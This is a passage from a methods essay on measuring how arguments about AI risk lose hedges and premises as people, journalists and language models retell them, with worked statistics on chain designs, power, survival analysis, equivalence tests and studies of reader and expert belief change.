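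Publication times can't always settle such questions. In Greenwich time, Olson's article appeared at 15:00, Exame's at 17:30, Stan's at 20:45 and 정's at 23:51, although the Korean page is dated the next day. Olson's article appeared exactly on the hour, which suggests that Axios may have received the paper in advance under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Reporters with advance copies could have written their articles in any order. Axios also changed its page within eight minutes, so a researcher who saves only the final version may miss what early readers saw and copied.

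### A survey figure over several years

The surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts have a longer history. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and added two more direct questions, each put to a random subset of them. The first asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. The second asked for the chance that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause this, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but different people answered the two questions.

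In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin retold the result in a *New York Times* essay. They wrote that a survey had asked over 700 researchers about AI risk, and that half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems. A median of 10% does mean that at least half of the answers were 10% or higher, but only some of the 700 researchers answered that question. The essay also left out the question's reference to an inability to control AI, so it attached the 10% figure to a claim much closer to the question whose median was 5%.

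The essay's opening question was whether readers would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. This analogy leaves out the possibility that people survive but are disempowered. It also replaces researchers who had published at machine-learning conferences with the people who built the plane. The number is unchanged, so a coder who checked only that would miss both changes.

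In a talk the same month, Harris and Raskin gave the figure as the chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI", keeping the question's stated cause but leaving out disempowerment. The essay left out a different part of the question, so someone who knew only the talk could not have written the essay's version. A later article's wording may show which of the two its writer used.

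In early 2024, Grace and colleagues published a new survey of 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A journalist who later wrote "more than a third" may have been reporting this survey accurately, but the phrase would look like a weakening if compared with the 2022 survey.

A bare "5%" is even harder to trace, because all three surveys produced that figure. If the text gives no date, link or question wording, the researcher should record the figure's parent as unknown.

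### "AI as Normal Technology" in the hands of both sides

The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, "AI as Normal Technology," is easy to misread. They explain that calling AI normal doesn't understate its impact, since electricity and the internet are also normal technologies in their sense. This explanation should be its own unit, because a retelling that omits it can turn a claim about how quickly society absorbs AI into a claim that AI hardly matters.

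Supporters and critics both have reasons to drop it. A supporter might write, "AI is just another technology, so people should stop panicking." A critic might write, "They think AI is just another technology, so they ignore the danger." Both summaries make the same mistake, for opposite purposes. A researcher who collected only critics' summaries would probably blame hostility for an error that the title encourages in supporters too.

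Replies need different treatment from summaries because critics concentrate on the claims they want to dispute. For Scott Alexander's reply, "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", coders should compare the source only with the passages in which he reports what Narayanan and Kapoor think. The share of retained units that are intact is a fairer measure here than overall retention, because a rebuttal isn't meant to cover the whole source.

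Coders should also check which argument a critic claims to have refuted. Narayanan and Kapoor's economic and safety cases are largely separate, so showing that businesses will adopt AI quickly would weaken the economic case but leave much of the safety case intact. A critic who says this refutes both has changed the structure of the argument, even if every quotation is exact.

The authors' position has also become more explicit. In November 2025, they co-wrote an essay in *Asterisk* magazine with people who wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology before the arrival of "strong AGI", but that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be. A retelling that now attributes that concession to them is accurate, even though the original essay's title doesn't reflect it. Researchers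 should therefore list an author's later statements with their dates and compare each retelling with the versions available when it appeared.

### Selection and alteration

A debate can become more extreme even if everyone copies accurately. Suppose 100 articles report a paper, 80 with its main hedge and 20 without. Other writers retell each unhedged article six times and each hedged article once, without changing anything. The next generation has 120 unhedged articles and 80 hedged ones, so the unhedged share has risen from 20% to 60%.

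This is selection, in which some versions produce more retellings than others. Alteration happens when a retelling differs from its own parent. A simple form of the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, separates the two:

total change = selection + alteration

To calculate selection, the researcher counts each parent article once for every retelling it produced, finds the unhedged share, and subtracts the unhedged share among all the parents. That gives 60% − 20%, or 40 percentage points. Alteration is the average change from parent to retelling. If 10 of the 80 writers who used a hedged article had dropped the hedge, 130 of the 200 retellings (65%) would be unhedged. Selection would then account for 40 points of the 45-point rise, and alteration for 5.

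The distinction affects how to address the problem. Training journalists to keep hedges would address the 5 points but do little about the other 40. A researcher who compared only the first and last generations couldn't tell the two apart. Ignoring articles that nobody retold would make the starting share wrong.

Selection can favor unhedged claims even if people don't prefer them. Yonhap's "within two years" reached several outlets because they publish the agency's copy, and the wording may not have mattered. To find out whether a missing hedge helps an article spread, the researcher would at least have to compare articles from outlets of similar size, published at about the same time.

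### Machine-written retellings

A language model may have written or translated part of the lineage, which is a growing problem. MK.ru's article translates "intelligence explosion" in several ways, including "information explosion", "explosion of intellectual data" and "intellectual take-off", and one of its sentences breaks off in the middle. A human translator would usually translate a repeated technical term more consistently. This looks like machine translation, but a hurried person could also have produced it.

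Disclosures don't help much in identifying machine-written text. 정's article states that ChatGPT made its picture, and Diario TI labels its illustration as AI-made, but neither disclosure covers the text. AI-writing detectors can be wrong, particularly about short or translated articles, so the researcher should use them only to choose which articles to ask about.

Using a language model also makes it harder to establish which texts a retelling came from. If a reporter pastes in a competitor's article and asks for a rewrite, the model may add details from the original paper, either because it searched the web or because its training data included the paper. The rewrite then has two sources, and the reporter may know of only one. Rewriting can also remove distinctive wording that would have linked the new article to its sources.

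The most useful comparison is between a lineage of arguments that ended before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and one that began afterwards, using texts of similar length from the same kind of outlet. A difference between them would not prove that models caused it, since newsrooms and the AI debate also changed in other ways. For current articles, it is better to ask the writers directly, record "unknown" when they don't answer, and check whether the results change without the doubtful cases.

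## Sample size and statistical analysis

A study with 30 chains of eight steps produces a spreadsheet of 240 coded rows, one per retelling. These rows are not 240 separate observations, because each retelling is based on the one before. If the person at step 2 drops P2, the claim that the owners' checks will miss the problem, the six people after them never see it. The spreadsheet then shows seven retellings without P2, although only one person dropped it.

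### Why the chain is the independent observation

One chain's mistakes can't affect another chain, so the number of chains matters more than the number of retellings. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* reports on 311 participants but calculates its required sample size as 54 chains.

The design effect shows how much information is lost by taking several observations from the same group:

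design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of retellings per chain, and ρ is the correlation between retellings from the same chain. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* applies the formula to students taught in the same seminar group. When ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and clustering doesn't reduce the effective sample size, but when ρ is 1, the eight retellings in a chain provide only as much information as a single retelling.

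With eight steps per chain and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3, or 3.1. The 240 retellings therefore carry about as much information as 240 ÷ 3.1, or 77, independent ones. Longer chains would hardly help, since at this correlation 30 chains are equivalent to at most 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100, independent retellings. Sixty chains of four steps also produce 240 retellings, but these are equivalent to about 126 independent ones.

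Real studies are often small by this measure. *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup* used 18 chains of ten steps. If the correlation within a chain were 0.3, those 180 transmissions would be worth about 49 independent ones. Most such correlations in educational research fall between 0 and 0.20, but each retelling is based on the one before it, so the correlation in a pilot will probably be higher.

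The formula is only a rough guide, because it uses the same correlation for every pair of retellings, and adjacent steps are more alike than distant ones. If adjacent steps correlate at 0.7, steps two apart at 0.7², and so on, the design effect is 3.8, and the 240 retellings carry about as much information as 63 independent ones. The formula also applies only to average fidelity over the whole chain. How precisely a study can estimate the rate of decline depends on how much that rate varies from one chain to another.

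### The main model

A retelling's fidelity depends on its step, on which side its source text takes, and on any difference between the sides in how quickly fidelity falls. It also depends on the peculiarities of its chain and its source text. In symbols:

F = β₀ + β₁T + β₂R + β₃(T × R) + chain + text + error

F is fidelity in percentage points. T is the natural logarithm of the step number, which is 0 at step 1 and 1.61 at step 5. A logarithm suits chains because most of the loss in fidelity comes in the early steps. R is 1 for a risk argument and 0 for a skeptical one.

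Suppose the estimates are β₀ = 80, β₁ = −20, β₂ = −2 and β₃ = −5. Between step 1 and step 5, fidelity falls from 80% to 48% for the skeptical texts and from 78% to 38% for the risk texts, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 10.

The interaction term, β₃, measures whether the two sides drift at different rates from step 1 onwards. But every source text has a fidelity of 100% before anyone retells it, so a gap at step 1 is also a difference in drift. If the first person to retell the risk text loses 20 points more than the first person to retell the other text, and the two sides then decline in parallel, β₃ is zero. The gap at step 5, β₂ + 1.61β₃, includes both differences, so it is a better main result.

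The chain and text terms are random effects, so the model treats the chains and texts as samples from larger populations. Each chain should have its own starting level and rate of decline, as in *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity*, a study of invented signals. Each source text should also have both.

Leaving out random effects that matter can produce false positives, and adding unnecessary ones can hide real differences. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) examines this trade-off by fitting five models that differ only in their random effects to the same simulated data. In simulations in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), one set of random effects gave false positives for a particular effect about 0.5% of the time, and another gave about 5%, the usual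 target. A test strict enough to have a 0.5% false positive rate will miss many real effects.

Fidelity is a count of intact units out of nine, so a straight line can predict impossible values such as −5%. A logistic model avoids this by predicting the odds that each unit is intact. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* uses this type of model for chains of baboons, with random effects for the chain and the animal.

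However, switching to odds can change the answer. Suppose fidelity falls from 90% to 80% for one side and from 60% to 40% for the other. The second fall is twice as large in percentage points, but the odds shrink by the same factor (from 9 to 4, and from 1.5 to 0.67), so a logistic model would find no interaction. The researcher should choose the scale in advance, and percentage points are easier for most readers to interpret.

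### Finding the sample size by simulation

Simulation can include everything that the design effect leaves out:

1. Use a pilot to choose plausible values for the β terms and for the variation among chains and texts.
2. Generate an artificial dataset with those values.
3. Fit the planned model and record whether it detects the gap.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The share of datasets in which the model detects the gap is the study's power.
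5. Repeat everything with a true gap of zero. The model should now report a gap about 5% of the time.

*PDXpower* (2024) does this for cancer experiments in which several mice carry tumours from the same patient. It generates 2,000 datasets for each combination of the number of tumour lines and the number of animals per line. A drift researcher can vary the number of texts and chains in the same way.

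A power estimate is only as reliable as the assumed effect size. *Information transfer* took its assumptions from an earlier study of 72 people and reduced the effects by a third to be cautious. The simulation gave 95% power with 54 chains, but the expected difference did not appear in the new data. A more varied sample is one of several possible reasons. Another is that small studies with striking results tend to overestimate effects, and reducing them by a third may not be enough. The simulation also gave each chain its own starting level but not its own rate of decline, although the final analysis included both. Leaving out this variation usually makes power look higher than it is.

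### Survival of single units

Survival analysis can show when hedges disappear and whether they disappear sooner than premises, which average fidelity can't. The hazard at each step is the number of units lost divided by the number that could have been lost. The share surviving is the product of (1 − hazard) over all steps so far.

Suppose 100 chains start with a hedge and 40 lose it at step 1, a hazard of 40%. Of the remaining 60 chains, 10 end there because no participant was available for step 2. Ten of the other 50 lose the hedge at step 2, a hazard of 20%. Survival through both steps is therefore 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Counting only the 40 hedges still visible after step 2 would give 40%, which treats the 10 unfinished chains as losses. Excluding those chains would give 40 out of 90, or 44%, which ignores that their hedges survived step 1.

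To compare the two sides, the researcher can fit a logistic model that predicts whether a unit still present at one step disappears at the next. The model needs random effects for chain and text, because a careless reteller can drop several units at once.

Half-lives are a convenient summary, but they can mislead when the rate of loss changes over time. Ghafouri and Ferrara report half-lives of 7 to 57 steps for the middle group of details in their news story, which includes dates and people's names. At a constant hazard, a half-life of seven steps would leave practically nothing after 100 steps. Yet between 25% and 50% of these details survived, because the losses slowed. Studies should therefore report the full survival curve alongside any half-life.

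Some lost units return at a later step. Participants who know the standard risk argument, for example, can restore a missing premise. *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*, a study of how people remember locations, assumes that participants use only what they have just received. If that held for arguments, a lost premise could return only by chance. A coder who misses a hedge at one step and finds it at the next will also record a false return.

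The simplest solution is to model losses and returns separately. Suppose a unit that is present has a 20% chance of disappearing at each step, and an absent one has a 5% chance of returning. After five steps, 39% of chains contain the unit, although only 33% have kept it throughout. The share eventually settles at 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%. An analysis that stopped tracking each chain at its first loss would wrongly predict that the unit eventually vanishes from all of them.

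### Estimating an attractor

Perez and colleagues estimate an attractor by plotting each text's final value against its initial value and fitting a straight line:

final = I + s × initial

I is the intercept and s the slope. The attractor's position is the value x that the chain leaves unchanged, so x = I + s × x, which gives:

position = I ÷ (1 − s)

Subtracting x from both sides of the original equation gives final − x = s × (initial − x). The slope s is therefore the fraction of a text's initial distance from the attractor that remains at the end. If s is 0, every text ends at the same point on average. If s is 1, the distances between texts don't change and there is no attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − |s|.

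This allows an estimate of the attractor in Ghafouri and Ferrara's assertiveness experiment. The gap between the more tentative and more assertive halves of their texts shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, so the slope is roughly 0.25 ÷ 3.06, or 0.08, and the strength is 1 − 0.08, or 0.92. With the attractor at about 4.4, the intercept I is about 4.05. The line predicts that a text starting at 2.4 ends at 4.2 and one starting at 7.2 ends at 4.6. These predictions are close to the reported group averages of 4.29 and 4.54.

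That was after 100 steps. If the pull was equally strong at every step, each step removed only about 2.5% of the remaining distance, and s would still be about 0.88 after five steps. A human chain of ordinary length might therefore converge very little, even if the attractor were just as strong in the long run.

Perez and colleagues checked their method by using the first 10 steps to predict the texts at step 50, and judged the match by eye. In their chains of Llama 3 models, the texts' positivity scores gathered around two values, but a straight line estimates only one attractor. If half of a set of AI arguments ended in alarm and half in reassurance, the estimated attractor could be a moderate view that no retelling expressed, so the researcher should always plot the final values.

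**Noisy scores.** A slope below 1 can also come from regression to the mean. A text that gets an unusually high assertiveness score partly by luck will probably score lower next time, even if the text hasn't changed. Suppose 80% of the variation in the initial scores reflects real differences and 20% is noise. If the retellings preserve assertiveness perfectly, the slope is still 0.8, which the method counts as an attractor with a strength of 0.2.

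Regression to the mean does not narrow the overall spread of scores, because new random errors replace the old ones. In the assertiveness experiment, the variance between texts fell by 98.5%, so noise can't explain the result. But noise would be a plausible explanation for a slope of 0.88, the value expected after five steps. To check, the researcher should have new raters score the source texts, then regress the new scores on the original ones. If that slope is also 0.88, the chains provide no evidence of an attractor. Averaging several ratings of each source text from the start reduces the problem.

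### Showing that there is no difference

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that the two sides drift equally, or that the study was too small to detect a difference. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) notes that researchers often treat such a result as evidence of no effect. He recommends specifying the smallest effect of interest in each direction and testing whether the data rule out effects that large. The researcher does this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two bounds.

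Suppose the bounds are ±10 points and the estimated gap at step 5 is 2 points. With a standard error of 4, the interval runs from about −5 to 9, so the researcher can conclude that any difference is smaller than 10 points. With a standard error of 7, it runs from about −10 to 14, and the researcher should report that the study found neither a difference nor equivalence.

In its rerun of the telephone game, for example, *The PIMMUR Principles* dismisses the difference between neutral prompts and requests for inaccuracy. The estimate for that difference was 0.044, four times the 0.011 for removing the request for accuracy. Only the smaller estimate was significant, because it was far more precise.

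The bounds need to be justified. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients say they feel slightly better when their pain falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. A drift researcher could similarly show readers retellings of different fidelity and find the smallest difference that changes how serious they think the danger is. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* had no such basis for its bounds and used a conventional small effect, which is acceptable if the researcher admits that the choice is only conventional. That study also ran its tests on estimates from a larger model, and a drift study can do the same with the mixed model.

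Someone repeating a drift study can base the bound on the original study. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation study, sets the bound at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the new data rule out an effect that large, the original study was probably too small to provide convincing evidence.

An alternative is a Bayes factor, which is how many times as probable the data are under one model as under another. For the factual passages, *Information transfer* reports a factor of 125 in favour of a model that leaves out the type of chain. For the fictional story, the factor was about 8. These values depend on what the researcher assumed beforehand about likely effects, so it is worth trying other assumptions.

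### Preregistration and multiple outcomes

A drift study that reports fidelity, retention, additions, strengthening, support and slant for several kinds of unit can involve many significance tests. With ten independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. *Information transfer* found an unpredicted interaction for the fictional story (p = 0.042) but not for the factual passage. A result like that is worth testing again but is weak evidence on its own.

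The researcher should name one main outcome and a few secondary ones, correct the tests of the secondary outcomes for multiple comparisons, and treat all other analyses as exploratory. With four secondary outcomes, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, only 0.004 passes, because 0.02 is above 0.0167.

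Preregistration, a dated public record of the plan, lets readers check that the researcher didn't choose the outcome measure after seeing the results. It should cover the codebook, the model, the sample size, the equivalence bounds and the rules for excluding data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and, before the results are known, agrees in principle to publish the study. *Information transfer* was a registered report, which helped its unexpected finding of no difference reach readers.

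PIMMUR logged five changes to its registration, with the reason for each and its likely impact. One change replaced a database that couldn't run the planned search. A drift researcher who finds that a hedge rule doesn't work should likewise log the new rule and report the results under both the old and new rules.

### Broken chains and shared ancestors

Chains that stop early reduce precision only slightly. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a stroke study, gives a version of the design effect for groups of unequal size:

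design effect = 1 + ρ × ((cv² + 1) × m − 1)

Here m is the average chain length, and cv is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by m. With an average of eight steps, a cv of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.3, the variation in length raises the design effect only from 3.1 to 3.25.

Bias is the greater danger when chains break. A mixed model can use the completed steps of a broken chain, but its results may be wrong if chains stop for reasons related to the missing retellings, for example because the text had become too garbled to repeat. The researcher should rerun the analysis with unfavourable guesses for the missing steps, such as 10 points less fidelity than the model predicts. If the conclusion reverses, it depends on the missing data.

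Published retellings have a similar problem because many of them derive from the same earlier retelling. Suppose 25 of 40 articles reprint a news agency's text that omits a hedge in the source, and 3 of the other 15 writers drop the hedge themselves. Counting articles gives a loss rate of 70% (28 of 40). But only 16 writers retold the source, counting the agency once, and 4 of them dropped the hedge, so the alteration rate is 25%.

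The researcher should analyse the link between each retelling and its parent text, and count unchanged reprints only when measuring how far a version spread. For confidence intervals, it is better to resample whole lineages than single articles. This requires several source texts, since a hundred retellings of one paper form a single lineage.

### A complete plan for the nine-unit texts

All the numbers in this plan are invented, and a pilot would have to replace them.

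| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Source texts | Eight matched pairs about AI, with nine units per text |
| Chains | 15 per text, five steps each (240 chains, 1,200 people) |
| Main outcome | Gap in fidelity between the two sides at step 5 |
| Smallest gap of interest | 10 percentage points |
| Main analysis | Mixed model with step, side and their interaction, and random starting levels and slopes for chain and text |
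| If the gap isn't significant | Equivalence test with bounds of ±10 points |
| Secondary outcomes, with Holm's correction | Retention, additions, support, and strengthened minus weakened claims |
| Exploratory analyses | Survival of each kind of unit, premise types |

Under the codebook, losing one "probably" lowers the score by 22 points. A 10-point gap would therefore arise if nearly half of the final risk retellings lost one more "probably" than their skeptical counterparts. A much smaller gap would be hard for a reader to notice.

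A rough calculation suggests that 240 chains are enough. Suppose fidelity at step 5 has a standard deviation of 18 points among chains from the same text, and the true gap has a standard deviation of 5 points among pairs. The variance of the measured gap for one pair is then 18²/15 + 18²/15 + 5², or 68.2. Averaging over eight pairs reduces the variance to 8.5, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points. The study would have a little over an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, and a similar chance of demonstrating equivalence if the true gap were zero. The researcher should confirm this by simulating the full model.

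With only 40 chains, a study using the same texts could reliably detect a gap of about 20 points but not one much smaller. Doubling the chains per text to 30 would reduce the standard error to 2.4. Spreading the original 240 chains over 16 pairs would reduce it to 2.6 without extra participants, though the team would have to write and test eight more pairs. Coding would take about 200 hours per coder, which is longer than collecting the data would take.

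Adding eight pairs of geoengineering texts would require another 1,200 people. The difference between the AI gap and the geoengineering gap has a standard error of about 4.1 points, because it combines the uncertainty in both gaps. The full study could therefore reliably detect a difference of about 12 or 13 points.

Suppose fidelity is 9 points lower for the AI risk texts than for the AI skeptical texts (95% confidence interval 2 to 16). The researcher can report that the risk arguments drifted further, but the gap may be too small to matter. If the geoengineering warnings also score 7 points lower than the reassurances, the two gaps differ by 2 points (90% confidence interval about −5 to 9). That interval lies within ±10 points, so the researcher can also report that any part of the gap specific to AI is smaller than 10 points.

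## What the results could show about public and expert debate

A gap in fidelity between risk arguments and skeptical arguments is a finding about what people did with sixteen texts. To draw a conclusion about the AI debate, a researcher has to rule out other explanations of the gap and then find out whether it affects what anyone believes. Readers might draw a larger claim from each result below than it supports.

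| Result | What it would support | What it would not support |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides lose hedges equally | Retellers drop authors' caution at similar rates on both sides. | The losses affect readers of both sides in the same way. |
| Only risk arguments become stronger | Retold warnings overstate what their authors wrote. | The original warnings were exaggerated. |
| Only skeptical arguments lose premises | Reassurance about AI often reaches people without its reasons. | Skeptics had weaker reasons to begin with. |
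| People strengthen claims while models moderate them | The tone of a retold argument depends on who or what retold it. | Models are more accurate. |
| Arguments drift in chains but not in published lineages | Professional writers retell more faithfully than participants in an experiment. | Readers pass on the articles faithfully. |

### Rival explanations

If both sides lose hedges equally, the reason may be that nearly all the hedges had already disappeared. Suppose 90% of the hedges on both sides disappear within two steps. A comparison at step 5 can't show whether one side lost its hedges sooner, but survival curves for the first two steps can. The control texts would show whether hedges disappear just as fast from arguments about geoengineering. An equal loss can also mislead people, because losing hedges makes the danger sound greater in a risk argument and smaller in a skeptical one.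 Someone who hears only one retelling may become too alarmed or too relaxed, while someone who hears both may end up with roughly the view the originals would have given them.

If only risk arguments become stronger, one possible explanation is that people prefer alarming claims. Another is that they strengthen warnings about any technology, which the geoengineering texts would show. A third is that they move tentative texts toward a moderate level of confidence, in which case warnings that start out certain should become weaker.

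Skeptical arguments could lose more premises because fewer people can guess the missing ones. Suppose retellers drop 20% of the premises on both sides at each step, but also have a 10% chance of restoring each missing risk premise. After five steps, 45% of the risk premises are present, compared with 33% of the skeptical ones. Repeating the comparison without the premises that people guessed in the completion test would remove this effect.

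People and models may differ only because the people wrote from memory and the models had the text available. A more moderate version of an argument can also be less accurate. If an author argues for a 90% chance and a model's version describes this as "a real possibility", it misreports the author, even if it sounds more reasonable.

Published retellings may look more faithful than those in the chains because fewer steps separate them from the source. For example, fidelity in the chains might fall from 80% at step 1 to 48% at step 5, while published articles average 78%. If most journalists worked directly from the paper, their articles are also at step 1, and the two results agree. The researcher should compare articles with chain retellings the same number of steps from the source, and include a sample of the articles that the search software rejected.

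### What retold texts do to readers

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how texts produced by their model chains affect people. For each kind of text, they recruited about 200 readers through the survey platform Prolific. Each person read either the original or a version that had gone through 100 model calls and a final call addressed to a human reader. None of the texts was about AI risk.

| Text | Measure | Original | After the chain |
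|---|---|---|---|
| Library news story | Correct answers to four factual questions | 81% | 42% |
| Hedged text on sweeteners | Credibility (1–7) | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Assertive text on sweeteners | Credibility (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Data privacy | Presents several perspectives fairly (1–7) | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Campus speaker | Presents both sides fairly (1–7) | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Campus speaker | Support for hosting the speaker (1–7) | 4.84 | 4.71 |

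After the chain, 88% of readers knew what share of residents supported the library project, but only 1% could name the councilman who opposed it. Readers of a retold AI debate might similarly remember a percentage but not who disputes it.

The credibility ratings are harder to interpret because one of the original sweetener texts was unusually tentative and the other unusually assertive. Readers rated both below 4, the midpoint of the scale. The chains moved both toward moderate confidence, which readers may have preferred. Without a moderately worded original for comparison, the experiment can't show that retelling would make an ordinary article more credible. Readers were also more willing to share the retold versions, by 1.0 points for the tentative text and 0.5 for the assertive one. If the same holds for AI arguments, altered versions would spread further than their originals.

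Ghafouri and Ferrara write that the retold text about the campus speaker presented the same arguments as the original, yet readers found it less balanced. But across their two policy debates, the chains had lost at least three quarters of the arguments' key terms, so readers may have noticed a real loss. People who never saw the original can't easily tell that a perspective is missing, and readers may have noticed too little of what the privacy text had lost. They still rated its fairness above the midpoint, although on average fewer than one of its three perspectives survived.

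Opinions on the issues barely changed. Support for hosting the speaker fell by 0.14 points (p = 0.50), which implies a 90% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.2, so any change was probably smaller than half a point on the seven-point scale. But readers of the retold version were less confident in their opinions (4.61 compared with 5.31), and they gave more weight to safety. Many of them probably already had views on free speech, so people who have heard little about AI risk may be easier to influence.

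### A survey before and after a talk

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 gives some support to that idea. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised its case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

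The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Among the 15 who had previously heard "a little" about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

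The attendees had chosen to come to an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. The study had no control group, so the argument's effect can't be separated from the pressure to agree with a speaker one has just heard. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less convinced than those who answered both. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, and the event may have changed how much people thought they had known. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk.

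The survey is reasonable evidence that hearing the argument from its author can shift newcomers' views in a receptive audience. It doesn't measure drift, because everyone heard the original argument. At a similar event, a researcher could ask people to explain the argument to a friend who wasn't there, then ask the friend the survey question.

One search for randomized studies of AI risk messages from 2025 and 2026 found none, but a single search can't show that none exist. To measure the effect of drift, in skeptical arguments as well as arguments for risk, a researcher needs three randomly assigned groups. One reads the source text, one reads retellings from step 5, and one reads something unrelated. Suppose their average estimates of the chance of losing control of AI are 30%, 26% and 20%. The source raised the estimate by 10 percentage points, and drift removed 4 of them. Without the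 third group, the researcher would know that drift made a difference of 4 points but not that this was 40% of the argument's effect. The second group should read many different retellings, because testing one retelling on 200 readers would measure only that retelling's effect.

### Rejecting an argument that its author never made

Experts may also learn the other side's argument from a summary. Suppose a summary of the risk text omits P4, the claim that some governments would refuse to shut down their computers. A skeptical expert might then object that people could just delete the copies. The objection is reasonable, but the original text already answers it with P4.

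The same can happen to the skeptical text. If a summary drops the reason given in P3, that owners would otherwise have to pay for the harm, an expert may object that companies hide their faults. In both cases the expert rejects a weaker argument than the one the author made, and the author may conclude that the expert is arguing in bad faith.

To measure how often drift leads experts to raise objections that the source already answers, a researcher can randomly give experts either the source text or a late retelling and ask for their main objection. Coders then check whether the source answers it. Experts who read the retelling should then read the source and say whether their objection still stands. If they replace it with another and remain just as doubtful, drift changed what they objected to but didn't cause the disagreement.

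### Counting one source several times

Drift can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. Suppose an expert thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and that each independent report of it is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 27, from 1:4 to 27:4, which is a probability of 87%. If all three reports come from one survey, the odds should rise only to 3:4, or 43%.

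Drift makes it easier to mistake retellings of one source for independent evidence. Once retellers have changed the wording and dropped the attribution, three versions of one survey can look like three separate findings. A retelling adds evidence only if the reteller checked the claim or knew something else that bears on it.

### Two months of direct discussion

If distorted retellings were the main reason experts disagree about AI risk, experts who explained their views to each other directly should come to agree much more. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists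 with a strong record of predicting events.

Participants read background material and debated online for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, in which they were asked to summarise each other's views.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The gap closed by about a fifth, but three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policy responses to AI as the reason. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. They consider this, along with the quality of the participants and the hours they spent, moderate evidence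 against the idea that poor understanding or too little engagement explains the disagreement.

That conclusion seems right for these 22 people, but it may not apply to others. The organisers looked for collaborative people who explained their reasoning well, and the participants could question their opponents directly. Misunderstanding could matter more among people who know the other side only from articles and posts. Small changes of mind also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields about whether such projects had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and the rest gave more complicated answers.

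The AI groups differed mainly in their expectations about the long term. Koçak and colleagues consider this finding consistent with their own analysis of podcasts. The groups also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting, so even a perfect retelling of the risk text's four premises might not have persuaded them.

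The size of the disagreement also depends on details that can easily be lost in retelling. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a near-total and lasting collapse. When the question covered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. A journalist who reported "20% versus 0.12%" as the chance of "an AI disaster" would exaggerate the disagreement. Reporting only the 40% and 30% figures would hide a large disagreement about this century. In a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the focus on extinction confusing. He considers extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

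For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Relying on peers is sensible if they examine the evidence separately, but if several of them changed their minds because of the same retold claim, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### The reconstruction test

A researcher can turn the mutual summaries into a direct test of misunderstanding:

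1. An author from each side writes a 150-word version of an argument they have defended in public, and the researcher divides it into units.
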